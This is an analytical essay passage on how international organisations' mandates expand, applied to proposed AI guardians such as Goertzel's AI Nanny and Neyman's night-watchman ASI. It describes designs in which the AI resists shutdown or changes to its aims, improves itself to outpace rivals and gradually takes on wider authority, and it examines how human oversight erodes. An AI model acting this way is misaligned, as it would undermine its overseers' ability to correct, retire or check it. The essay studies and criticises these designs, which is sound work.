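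Organisations also retreated when their sponsor did. Within a year of Donald Trump's election in November 2016, the climate share of hiring at development organisations sponsored mainly by the United States fell by about 26 points relative to organisations led by other states, although climate change had not become less of a problem. Across all American-led organisations, the fall was about 9 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

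Liu argues that senior staff usually start these changes, although the findings could also mean that governments order them. If governments were directing the changes, they should have paid for them in advance. Liu tested this with 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which are payments that a donor restricts to a particular purpose. In the 90 organisations that both sets of data covered, more climate money in one year did not predict more climate hiring in the next. Liu also interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organisations. Two former senior officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that its leaders "need to look for other things to do" when there is no financial crisis.

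Staff can also go further than the sponsor wants. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, an American Treasury official, argued that the IMF should not be an expert on climate, although the administration he served favoured international cooperation on the subject. On Liu's account, officials look for work that will keep their organisation important to its main sponsor, so the sponsor influences the direction in which it grows without having to ask.

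This account is persuasive, but two parts of it are weaker than the rest. A government can steer an organisation without earmarking any money, for instance by telephoning its head or threatening its general budget, so the funding test does not prove that staff acted alone. Liu also had to use judgement in classifying some sponsors. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu treated them as uninterested in general international cooperation on it. That may be right, but another researcher might have classified them differently.

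The account also needs some adjustment for peacekeeping, because a mission has less freedom than a development bank, which can hire a climate specialist without asking permission. The Council lists a mission's tasks in detail, and governments decide whether to send the troops. Staff initiative is therefore likely to matter more in a mission's civilian work than in its use of force.

Liu's finding about retreat fits the history of peacekeeping fairly well. After the Americans announced that they were leaving Somalia, Boutros-Ghali wanted to keep the option of disarming the factions by force, but the Council removed it. In 2026 the Council reduced the mission in South Sudan under American pressure, although the country was not safe. In both cases, a change in American policy mattered more than what officials wanted or what the population needed.

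### Work that nobody wanted

South Sudan is also the best example of the situation driving expansion. No official had planned to shelter tens of thousands of people on UN bases, no government had proposed it, and UNMISS's leaders resisted the job for years. Self-interest can't explain why they ended up policing the sites, and the Council approved that work only after it had begun.

Need alone does not produce a larger mission, though. Few populations have needed one more than the Rwandan Tutsi did in April 1994, when the Council cut UNAMIR to about 270 people. Liu's results also suggest this, since climate change affected every organisation's members but only the organisations with an interested sponsor took it up. The situation often determines what a mission would have to do next, but its sponsors determine whether it gets the authority and means to do it. The main exception is a sudden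 emergency, as in Juba, where the soldiers at the gates had to decide before UN headquarters could.

What a situation requires also depends on how the sponsors worded the mandate. Sponsors who mandate an outcome also choose, perhaps without noticing, much of the work that follows from it, though the commander may feel that circumstances leave no choice.

### Gaza and the Board of Peace

In Gaza, the main sponsor of the Board of Peace enlarged the new organisation's remit before it had begun to govern. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect in October 2025 under President Trump's 20-point plan. On 17 November the Security Council endorsed the plan in resolution 2803, by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The Council accepted the Board, chaired by Trump, as a transitional administration for Gaza until the Palestinian Authority had completed a programme of reforms,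 and authorised an International Stabilization Force to demilitarise the territory. Both mandates end on 31 December 2027, "subject to further action by the Council" (United Nations, 2025).

In January 2026 the United States invited dozens of world leaders to join the Board and attached a charter, which The Times of Israel published (Magid 2026, *Full text*). Under Article 1 the Board promotes stability and lawful government in "areas affected or threatened by conflict", and the charter does not mention Gaza. *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), a legal analysis from Just Security, says the omission was apparently deliberate, so that the Board could work on other conflicts.

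The charter names Trump personally as chairman, so he could keep the post after leaving the presidency. He chooses which states to invite and can block the Board's decisions. He is also "the final authority" on what the charter means, a power that did much to enlarge the High Representative's role in Bosnia. The Board dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November. The first renewal deadline is in 2027, about six weeks before the Council's authorisation for Gaza runs out. Trump could therefore keep the Board going after its UN mandate ends.

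This expansion is formal but unusual, because the governments that signed the charter agreed to a general role for the Board and the Security Council did not. The Council's mandate for the Board still covers only Gaza. The general role also carries little authority. Just Security points out that the Board cannot send a stabilisation force to another country without the Council's approval or the host's consent, and that it cannot make anyone pay for its work.

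Neither ambitious staff nor a local emergency explains the wider remit. The charter was ready before the Board's launch on 22 January, and there had been little success in Gaza to build on. The preamble refers to institutions that have "too often failed", which fits the Trump administration's low opinion of existing international bodies. But principal-agent theory does not fit this kind of organisation well, because it assumes that the principal can supervise the agent. Trump leads the main sponsor and also chairs the Board. Unless he resigns, only a unanimous vote of an executive board he appoints can replace him, and only for incapacity.

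Lawyers had questioned the arrangement before the charter appeared. *The Security Council as Architect?* (Southey 2025) compares it with the UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor, which answered to the Secretary-General and the Council. The Board is not a UN body, and many lawyers hold that the Council may not delegate its powers to an outside body without keeping proper oversight. Southey's other main objection is about self-determination. The Palestinians have not consented to the Board, whereas the East Timorese had voted for independence before the UN governed them. Resolution 2803 also makes a path to Palestinian statehood depend on reform and redevelopment. The International Court of Justice had advised in July 2024 that the right to self-determination could not depend on negotiations with the occupying power.

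The legal scholar Janelle Diller writes in The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026) that the resolution contains few safeguards, and that the Board's legal status is so unsettled that people it harms may not know whom to hold responsible. She thinks the states on the Board, and the UN itself, could be liable. The European Union has stayed out of the Board, citing "serious doubts" about whether its charter is compatible with the UN Charter, according to Wisdorff's *The Board of Peace*, a July 2026 briefing for the European Parliament.

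Supporters of resolution 2803 mostly argued that the alternative was war. Panama's representative told the Council that "the perfect is the enemy of the good". Sierra Leone raised serious legal objections but still voted in favour. Wisdorff reports a similar argument for the Board, that no other plan has comparable American influence and potential money behind it. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have joined the Board. These are good reasons to give a flawed body a temporary job in Gaza, but not to give it a role everywhere else, since the ceasefire did not depend on a wider role.

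The Board has so far done little even in Gaza. Governments pledged $17 billion in February 2026 but had paid very little of it by July. In June the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the Board would become an international non-governmental organisation. Critics saw this as a way to avoid oversight by Congress, and it seems hard to reconcile with the Council's description of the Board as a transitional administration. On 17 November the Board warned the Council that the ceasefire was at risk, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026).

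On 29 November Israel signed an agreement on the status of the stabilisation force and said it would admit a first pilot deployment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. The troops are to come from Morocco and Uganda. But Hamas had not disarmed, and Israel was still keeping out the Palestinian committee that was supposed to run Gaza's public services, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026). A sponsor can evidently widen an organisation's remit on paper much faster than the organisation can carry out its existing tasks.

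### An agent without self-interest

Officials' self-interest is only one cause of mandate expansion. UNMISS became a police force against its leaders' wishes, and the Board of Peace got its general remit from its main sponsor. A minimal AI guardian might be disinterested, since its designers need not give it a career to advance or a budget to defend, but that would leave most of the problem unsolved.

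Some of the growth that comes from inside an organisation is well meant. The officials Barnett and Finnemore describe often expand their work because they believe a secure country needs elections, human rights and trained judges. An agent with no interests of its own would still need some view of what makes people safe.

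## What would a minimal AI guardian be asked to do, and is that minimal?

A minimal AI guardian's written instructions would determine what it thinks makes people safe. Nobody has written binding instructions, but two proposals are detailed enough to examine clause by clause: AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" (2011) and Eric Neyman's "night-watchman ASI" (2025). Neyman took the name from Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which is part of why it sounds reassuring.

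### Nozick's night watchman

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a legitimate state may guard against violence, theft and fraud and enforce contracts, but may do no more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, such a state does not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from themselves.

Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person. Suppose a murderer is about to kill three people, and a bystander can prevent this only by killing a fourth, who is innocent. On Nozick's view, the bystander may not kill the innocent person, even though doing so would mean fewer murders. A state that accepts this view can protect people from murder, but it must follow rules about which acts are allowed, even when breaking one would prevent more murders.

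Nozick also described how a protective agency might become a state. At first there is no government, and people pay private agencies to protect them. The agencies merge or defeat one another until one dominates the area. It then forbids outsiders to enforce their own rights by methods it considers too risky to its clients. The Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* (2023) explains that Nozick called this agency an "ultraminimal state", because it has a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay. The ban leaves the outsiders worse off, so the agency owes them compensation. The natural compensation is to protect them too, and when the agency does, it becomes the minimal state.

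Nozick meant this story to defend the state by showing that one could arise without violating anyone's rights. But the agency starts with a contract to protect a few customers and ends with a monopoly on force and a duty to people who never hired it, and nobody planned either outcome. Little in the story would restrain the agency afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it has no competitors to keep its prices down or its service good, and that Nozick mentioned no constitutional limits on it.

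### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, feared that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill. He thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that governments were too slow to watch it closely, and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. He therefore proposed a weaker AI, about as far above people as people are above apes, to keep order while researchers worked on the harder problem.

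The Nanny would have access to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. Goertzel gave it three positive tasks:

- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers;
- block any new technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals;
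- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

He also said the Nanny should have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals.

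Goertzel called this a simplified sketch, so its exact wording should not carry too much weight, but oddly, no clause directly tells the Nanny to prevent catastrophes. It would prevent them because a catastrophe would cause many involuntary deaths, or because a dangerous technology would interfere with its other goals. Those goals include ending scarcity, so a technology that could never hurt anyone might still count as a threat if, for example, it let one company corner the supply of something everybody needs. The Nanny can block any technology that threatens a goal on its list, so each worthy goal on the list gives it more to police.

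Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But if the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, he suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If somebody solved them after 20 years, he thought people could quite comfortably wait out the other 180. A journal version of the argument, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would permanently prevent the Singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence.

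According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the AI risk writers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If so, there is much less reason to build the weaker system first. Goertzel's best answer is that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it makes itself vastly more intelligent, and that his Nanny would not try to make itself vastly more intelligent.

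### The night-watchman ASI

Neyman's guardian would do exactly that. Neyman works at the Alignment Research Center, which researches the theory of making AI safe. Neyman wrote *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* after a week's visit to Forethought, which did not endorse the proposal. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

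The essay assumes that researchers have learned to build AI systems they can trust, but that states are racing towards superintelligence and might go to war over it. The guardian could then be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. Its main duty would be to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the guardian would warn it that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the guardian would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. Neyman accepts that the great powers might insist on exceptions, perhaps even for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

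Four further duties would keep the guardian able to do this work. It would watch the world as unintrusively as possible. It would either stop anyone from training an AI that could rival it or audit the new system to make sure it was safe. It would improve itself so that people's AI systems could become more capable without overtaking it, and it might take part in the world economy to pay for this. It would also resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance.

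Neyman then adds three duties that go beyond keeping the peace. The first is to stop premature claims to space. The essay imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave England's rivals all of Canada and England the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody should respect it now, because its signatories did not know what they were trading and could not speak for later generations. So if Singapore bought a large region of space today and sent probes to settle it, the guardian would stop the probes. The second duty is to prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power permanently. The third is to stop "underhanded" negotiating tactics such as extortion. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

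### Sorting the duties

A simple test of whether a duty belongs to the core purpose is whether the guardian could, without that duty, still prevent the catastrophes that justify building it. The table applies this test to both proposals. It leaves out the Nanny's handover and inhibitions, which are limits on its role.

| Duty | Proposal | Place in the scheme | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism | Night watchman | Core purpose | Mostly act-based |
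| Block technologies that threaten its other goals | AI Nanny | Partly core, partly additional | Outcome-based |
| Watch the world | Both | Needed for the core | Outcome-based: know enough to act in time |
| Stop or audit rival AIs | Night watchman | Needed for the core | Act-based, with an outcome-based test for audits |
| Improve itself | Night watchman | Needed for the core | Outcome-based: stay ahead |
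| Resist unauthorised shutdown or changes | Night watchman | Needed for the core | Act-based |
| Stop early claims to space | Night watchman | Additional | Act-based |
| Stop underhanded negotiation | Night watchman | Additional | Act-based |
| Prevent lock-in | Night watchman | Additional, though disputable | Outcome-based |
| Help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | AI Nanny | Additional | Outcome-based |

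Preventing lock-in is the hardest duty to classify as core or additional. Neyman's stated goal is "existential security", which covers both preventing major catastrophes and not throwing away the value of the long-term future, so preventing lock-in is part of the core by that definition. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also treats preventing autocracy and delaying decisions about space as important, but as ways to keep humanity's options open. This is a sensible aim, but it requires quite different judgements from stopping an engineered virus, for which a guardian needs to understand biology. The guardian would have to decide whether a new constitution, a monopoly or a state religion might become permanent. That means forming opinions about politics and acting on them, which is much closer to governing.

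Defining a duty by the acts it forbids doesn't always keep it narrow. People disagree about which negotiating tactics are underhanded, so a guardian told to "stop underhanded negotiation" would have to judge ordinary diplomacy. "Stop anyone from releasing a virus that could kill millions" is a much narrower instruction.

The duty to audit rivals also grows with the rest of the list, because an audit has to establish that another AI will not do anything the guardian would want to prevent. A guardian that polices negotiations must check how a foreign ministry's AI bargains, and one that polices claims to space must check what a mining company's AI intends to do with an asteroid. The Nanny's power to block technologies has the same problem. Removing the additional aims would therefore also shrink the powers that support the core.

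Even for the minimal purpose that remained, the guardian would need enormous powers. It would have to notice somebody making a virus in a small laboratory, oversee the training of every powerful AI and stay stronger than all of them. In this respect it resembles Nozick's protective agency, which could not do its job reliably while others enforced justice in ways it thought too risky. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, a guardian that forbids countries to build their own superintelligence would owe something to those it leaves worse off. Neyman's plan to let other AI systems become more capable as the guardian improves might serve as partial compensation, though the essay doesn't present it that way.

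### Does the proposal go beyond a night watchman?

A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* complained that it "smuggles in concepts beyond the night watchman". The commenter doubted that any major country would give up invasion as a last resort, and argued that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, since each side uses whatever leverage it has. They also considered the space clause unnecessary because later generations ignore absurd claims. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, for example, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands beyond Europe between them, and most of the world took no notice. The commenter concluded that if extinction is a real danger, the guardian should not also be settling international conflicts, and if it is not, people should aim for something much better than a night watchman.

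The objection seems right about negotiation. The guardian could prevent wars and pandemics even if governments kept bullying one another at summits. The objection is weaker about space. England and France could ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas because they could send their own ships and fight for what they took. If a guardian had banned war, the first country to occupy a star system might keep it forever.

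Another commenter made a more general version of this point. Countries now bargain knowing that war is possible if talks fail, so a guardian that bans war changes what happens when they don't agree. On Earth the fallback might be existing property rights without the threat of war. But nobody owns the stars, so the guardian's designers would have to decide in advance what happens when two countries want the same one. If this is right, keeping the peace requires some rule about space, which is the kind of question Neyman had hoped to leave for later.

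The duty to keep the peace is also unclear. One commenter asked what the guardian should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began to massacre a regional minority and the minority tried to secede. Neyman's list includes genocide, so the guardian would have to stop the massacre. But a duty to keep the peace does not settle the political question of whether the guardian should then recognise the new border or prevent the government from retaking the region.

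In the essay, Neyman responds to such worries by arguing that the guardian's role is "pretty limited". Roughly speaking, it just keeps the peace, and it does not decide how to allocate the universe. It is also meant to be transitional. Countries might later agree to form a world government, which the guardian would allow as long as nobody was coerced. Its designers would have far better AI advisers than anyone has now, so there is no need to write its constitution yet. Neyman concedes that some ways of specifying the guardian's role could cause lock-in, and wants the guardian's designers to avoid them.

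This defends the core duties well, since a guardian that stops an invasion and then does nothing more leaves people free to settle their own affairs. The argument is weaker for the space clause, because deciding which claims are premature is a large part of deciding how to allocate the universe. The guardian would block some countries' claims as premature and eventually allow others, and the essay admits that it has no worked-out account of when to switch from blocking to allowing.

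Forethought's later proposal for guardians on space probes also includes possible duties beyond its core ones. The core duties are to protect property rights and to prevent anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Contract enforcement is optional, and is included because someone who breaks a deal with a distant galaxy might go unpunished for millions of years. Nozick's minimal state enforced contracts too. But the proposal also suggests that the guardians could "maybe" collect taxes and spend them on public goods, which is hard to distinguish from governing.

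A guardian could also have a shorter list than Neyman's. Another commenter, who came up with the idea independently, would have it prevent rival superintelligences and "self-replicating weapons", such as engineered viruses, and thought that general peacekeeping would be much more complicated. The shorter list would avoid most of the disputes over Taiwan, secession and diplomacy. But it would not cover conventional invasion or nuclear war, and a war between countries afraid of falling behind in AI is one of the two dangers that led Neyman to propose a guardian.

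### Rules for ambiguity, amendment and retirement

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests ways to settle disputes about what the guardian should do. The treaty would settle those that its drafters could foresee. For the rest, Neyman suggests a body like a court, made up of people, AI systems or people with AI assistance. Alternatively, the guardian could predict what a named panel of people would agree on, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength.

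These options differ in who makes the final decision. A real panel could tell the guardian that it was wrong. If the guardian only predicted what a panel would say, it would be interpreting its own mandate, as Bosnia's High Representative did, though by a prescribed method. Another drawback of the bargain among powers is that it would give little weight to weak countries, which are the most likely to need protection from an invasion.

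Changing the guardian's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman does not want the rules to name the United States or China, because either might be unimportant in a hundred years. A treaty from the Middle Ages that still gave the Vatican great power would seem strange today. But somebody then has to decide which countries count as major, and the essay leaves that open.

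A consensus rule makes formal expansion difficult, which suits a guardian that is supposed to stay minimal, but it makes retiring the guardian just as difficult. A single power that benefited from the guardian could keep it in place, much as one permanent member of the Security Council can keep the UN mission in Kosovo open. Unlike Goertzel's Nanny, Neyman's guardian has no set end date, so it would be temporary only if the major powers all came to want it retired.

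### Illustration: a target of 0.1 per cent

Neither proposal sets a numerical limit on risk. But "existential security" is an outcome, and a treaty drafter who wanted to make it precise might well specify a number. The figures in this illustration are invented.

Suppose the treaty tells the guardian to keep the risk of a global catastrophe below 0.1 per cent a year. Without a guardian, direct attacks contribute 0.05 per cent, laboratory accidents 0.08 per cent and the collapse of states 0.04 per cent. When risks are this small, we can get the total, to a very good approximation, by adding them:

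0.05 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.17 per cent

The guardian now stops every attack. The remaining risk is 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 per cent, so it must remove just over 0.02 percentage points more to reach the target. It could cut the risk from laboratories by just over a quarter, which might mean inspecting them, licensing their staff and closing some of them. Or it could cut the risk from collapsing states by just over half, which might mean propping up governments, feeding their people and training their police, much as the UN set out to do in Somalia. In both cases the guardian would be following its instructions under the treaty.

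An act-based mandate would avoid this. If the treaty only required the guardian to stop a list of attacks, the guardian would stop them and leave laboratories and governments alone. But the 0.12 per cent annual risk of catastrophe would remain, which adds up to about an 11 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over a century. That chance would be about 16 per cent with no guardian and about 9.5 per cent with a guardian that just met the target.

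In this example, the narrow mandate gets most of the benefit but leaves a little under two percentage points of extra risk over the century. Someone who thinks that letting the guardian regulate laboratories or support governments would add more than two points to the chance of a permanent and equally disastrous tyranny should still prefer the narrow mandate. Other figures could easily change the answer. If attacks were only a small part of the total risk, a guardian that only stopped attacks would hardly be worth building.

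Whether the guardian needs to enter laboratories to meet the target also depends on risk estimates. If the true risk from laboratories were 0.05 per cent instead of 0.08, stopping the attacks would bring the total down to 0.09 per cent, and the guardian would have no reason to enter any laboratory. Those laboratory risks correspond to one catastrophe every 2,000 years and one every 1,250 years. They could not be distinguished using any historical record, so the guardian's own estimate would probably determine whether it had authority over the world's laboratories.

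## Would emergencies, demand and success enlarge an AI guardian's role?

A guardian told to secure an outcome could end up regulating laboratories without exceeding its instructions. Its designers could avoid that by giving it a short list of acts to stop instead, but events might still enlarge its role. UN peacekeepers in South Sudan were policing whole settlements within a year of opening their gates to civilians, and events had pushed them into it more than the wording of their mandate.

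To test this, imagine a guardian with one act-based job, which is to stop anyone from making or releasing an engineered virus that could kill millions. Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* considers a similar option, splitting the guardian's work among several systems, one of them for biological threats. The imagined guardian can watch laboratories and seize dangerous material. Suppose that its designers have made it follow its instructions, that the major powers can change its mandate only unanimously, and that a panel of people rules on unclear cases.

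### A natural pandemic

In the guardian's third year, a new strain of bird flu begins to spread between people. The guardian notices within days because it has to check every unusual outbreak for an engineered virus. This strain arose naturally, and although the guardian could stop the outbreak, its mandate covers only engineered viruses.

Refusing to help could let millions of people die. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, the first two years of COVID-19. The new flu would be just as bad for its victims whether a terrorist released it or it spread from ducks. The guardian should surely do something, but deciding what to do is harder.

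During an outbreak, the guardian could publish the virus's genome, a vaccine design and a forecast, and leave everything else to health ministries. That would be a new task, but it would give the guardian no authority over anyone. If vaccine factories were slow and several governments refused to close their airports, however, the guardian might be able to stop the outbreak only by imposing quarantines itself. Stopping a bioterrorist means using force against someone who is planning mass murder, whereas a quarantine would confine millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The guardian would have to decide how much freedom and income they should lose for other people's safety. Governments disagreed about that during COVID-19, and knowing more about the virus would not have settled all their disagreements.

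The major powers formally decide whether to extend the mandate. But an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, and one government could hold up the vote to get something in return. The panel could act in an afternoon, just by ruling that a virus counts as "engineered" if human activity, such as intensive poultry farming, helped to produce it. This reading is strained, but so was the one that gave Bosnia's High Representative the power to make laws, and few governments would complain with so many lives at stake. An emergency thus tends to move the decision from the people who can amend a mandate to the people who can interpret it. In this case, the panel would also be relying on the guardian's own forecast of the deaths.

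The panel might not even have to broaden the word's meaning. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory. A guardian that had to wait for certainty about an outbreak's origin would act too late to stop a real attack. A sensible mandate would therefore let it act on suspicion, and it would then sometimes act against natural outbreaks even though nobody had decided to expand its role.

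Goertzel's AI Nanny has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. This safeguard would not help here, because a large majority would probably be begging the guardian to act, and the inhibition would allow any expansion of its role that people wanted at the time.

The new task of stopping natural outbreaks would probably be permanent, although the quarantine would end with the outbreak and the panel could limit its ruling to this one virus. When the next natural outbreak came, anyone who wanted to return to the original mandate would have to argue for letting people die of something the guardian had stopped last time. The guardian would not need to keep the authority to quarantine, though, particularly if it had given health ministries information the first time and left the orders to them.

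### A border dispute

Two neighbouring countries claim the same river valley, and their armies are gathering on either side. Both governments would privately accept a compromise, but neither is willing to be seen giving way. They ask the guardian to draw the border. It has just saved millions of lives, it can read every old treaty and land register, and it has no ties to either country.

The two governments have consented, but nobody has asked the people who live in the valley, and the other major powers might worry about which border the guardian would rule on next. Those powers could block a formal change to the guardian's mandate, but it might not need one. If both governments promised in advance to follow the guardian's opinion, that opinion would have much the same effect as a binding judgment. This would expand the guardian's role in practice, and it would be hard to object to because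 the guardian would only have answered a question.

Refusal would do much less harm than in the pandemic because other judges are available, though the two countries might still fight and thousands of people might die. In 1990 Libya and Chad took their dispute over the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert they had fought over, to the International Court of Justice. The court ruled for Chad in February 1994, and the last Libyan troops left at the end of May. One commenter on Neyman's essay doubted that even a perfectly aligned and transparent AI could be a better judge than an impartial human. If that is right, the two governments would lose very little by going to the court instead.

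The ruling would be very hard to reverse, because governments want borders to be permanent and people rely on them when they build houses and roads. If the losing country kept its soldiers in the valley, the guardian would have to enforce its decision or let everyone see that governments could ignore it. The losing country would also have a new reason to keep the guardian's inspectors out of its laboratories. Something like this happened in Somalia, where UN interference in local politics helped to turn General Aidid against the mission. A guardian would be strong enough to inspect the laboratories anyway, but it would have to use force where the government had previously agreed to inspections.

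So the guardian should refuse the governments' request. Refusing should be easier for it than it was for the peacekeepers at the gates in Juba, because the governments, unlike the crowd there, can seek help elsewhere.

### What people say about AI in government

Both requests in this example are invented. Surveys give some idea of whether people would want an AI to take on more authority, but the results vary widely with the question asked.

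The highest figures come from Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40. In it, 41 per cent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control over most public policy, and 49 per cent were opposed. To reduce deaths from war, 35 per cent would give an AI control of all the world's largest militaries. These numbers are probably too high, because the question about lawmakers began by telling people that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, and Rasmussen ran the poll with StoppingSocialism.com, a campaigning website.

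Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked a more neutral question in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults. Sixty per cent said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27 per cent would accept a big or small one. People were much more willing to let AI look for wrongdoing. Seventy per cent wanted it to have at least a small role in searching for financial crimes, and 61 per cent in identifying suspects. This roughly matches the division between a guardian's core job and the extra work in the example.

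The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Of these, 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when CIP asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose to have an AI decide for them. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. In answer to another question, 66 per cent said AI should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. The respondents were mostly young, urban internet users, so the gap between the figures matters more than their exact values. Many people evidently think that an AI would decide well and still don't want it to decide. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to make community decisions for them, so respondents'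 objection was partly to having anyone else in charge.

Europeans gave a similar answer about work. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 per cent preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich, in which people consistently regarded fully autonomous AI decisions in public administration as illegitimate. They were more accepting when an AI supported a human official.

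Voters have been even less enthusiastic than survey respondents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of respondents approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. But AI candidates and parties in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark and Japan won few votes despite attracting press coverage. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next.

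At present, then, few people seem to want an AI to rule them, though many have a low opinion of their current rulers. In CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, based on surveys across 2025, 58 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. But they were thinking of chatbots, and none had seen an AI stop a pandemic. CIP suspects that attitudes to delegation will change. People's views in ordinary times are also a poor guide to what they would ask for in an emergency, when they have no time to think about who will hold the power afterwards.

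### Ten quiet years

After the bird flu, the guardian goes ten years without an engineered outbreak. Finance ministries start to question why they still fund human biosecurity agencies. They close disease-monitoring laboratories and stop replacing stockpiles of masks, and universities train fewer epidemiologists because there are no jobs for them.

The guardian's mandate and its work have not changed, yet people depend on it far more because dozens of governments have separately cut their own agencies. Their budget decisions hardly mentioned the guardian, and each government could reason that the guardian would protect its citizens whether or not the government kept its own agency. Nobody asked the guardian to do more, so it had no request to refuse. It could have warned governments against the cuts, but insisting would have meant telling parliaments how to spend public money.

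Some invented figures show why the cuts would look sensible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody seriously attempts an attack. The guardian misses 1 per cent of attempts and the human agencies miss 40 per cent, and whether one misses an attempt has no effect on whether the other does. With both at work, the annual risk of a successful attack is

10% × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.04%

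The other combinations work the same way:

| | Guardian on | Guardian off |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies funded | 0.04% a year | 4% a year |
| Agencies closed | 0.1% a year | 10% a year |

While the guardian is on, closing the agencies adds only 0.06 percentage points to the annual risk, and a finance minister might well accept that to save money. But if the guardian is then switched off, the annual risk is 10 per cent instead of 4. The closures therefore make the guardian more dangerous to retire, even though nobody has voted to keep it permanently.

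The quiet decade is also weaker evidence for the guardian than it looks. With the agencies alone, and a risk of 4 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without a successful attack would still be about 66 per cent (0.96 to the power of 10). To find out how many attacks the guardian had stopped, governments would have to rely on its own records or keep enough experts to check them, but they have just laid those experts off.

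Cutting protection after a success sometimes makes sense. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, which left younger people without immunity but saved money and spared them the vaccine's side effects. Unlike the smallpox campaign, the guardian would only be holding the threat back. The knowledge needed to make a virus would still exist, and would probably be easier to use than it was ten years earlier.

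Governments could reverse the cuts, but it takes years to train epidemiologists, and longer if nobody is left to teach them. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 51 per cent of Americans were already extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, though the survey did not measure any actual decline. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A much smaller loss of expertise would be enough to weaken control of the guardian. If the panel that interprets the guardian's mandate has no virologists to consult, it can hardly correct the guardian about a virus.

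### The argument from better results

A long run of success would also help people who think the guardian should do more. AI companies were already at odds over their general argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. On this view, refusing an AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters argue similarly that people should drive far less once self-driving cars have a better safety record than human drivers.

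Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up democratic legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. According to Castro, Axios stood by its report.

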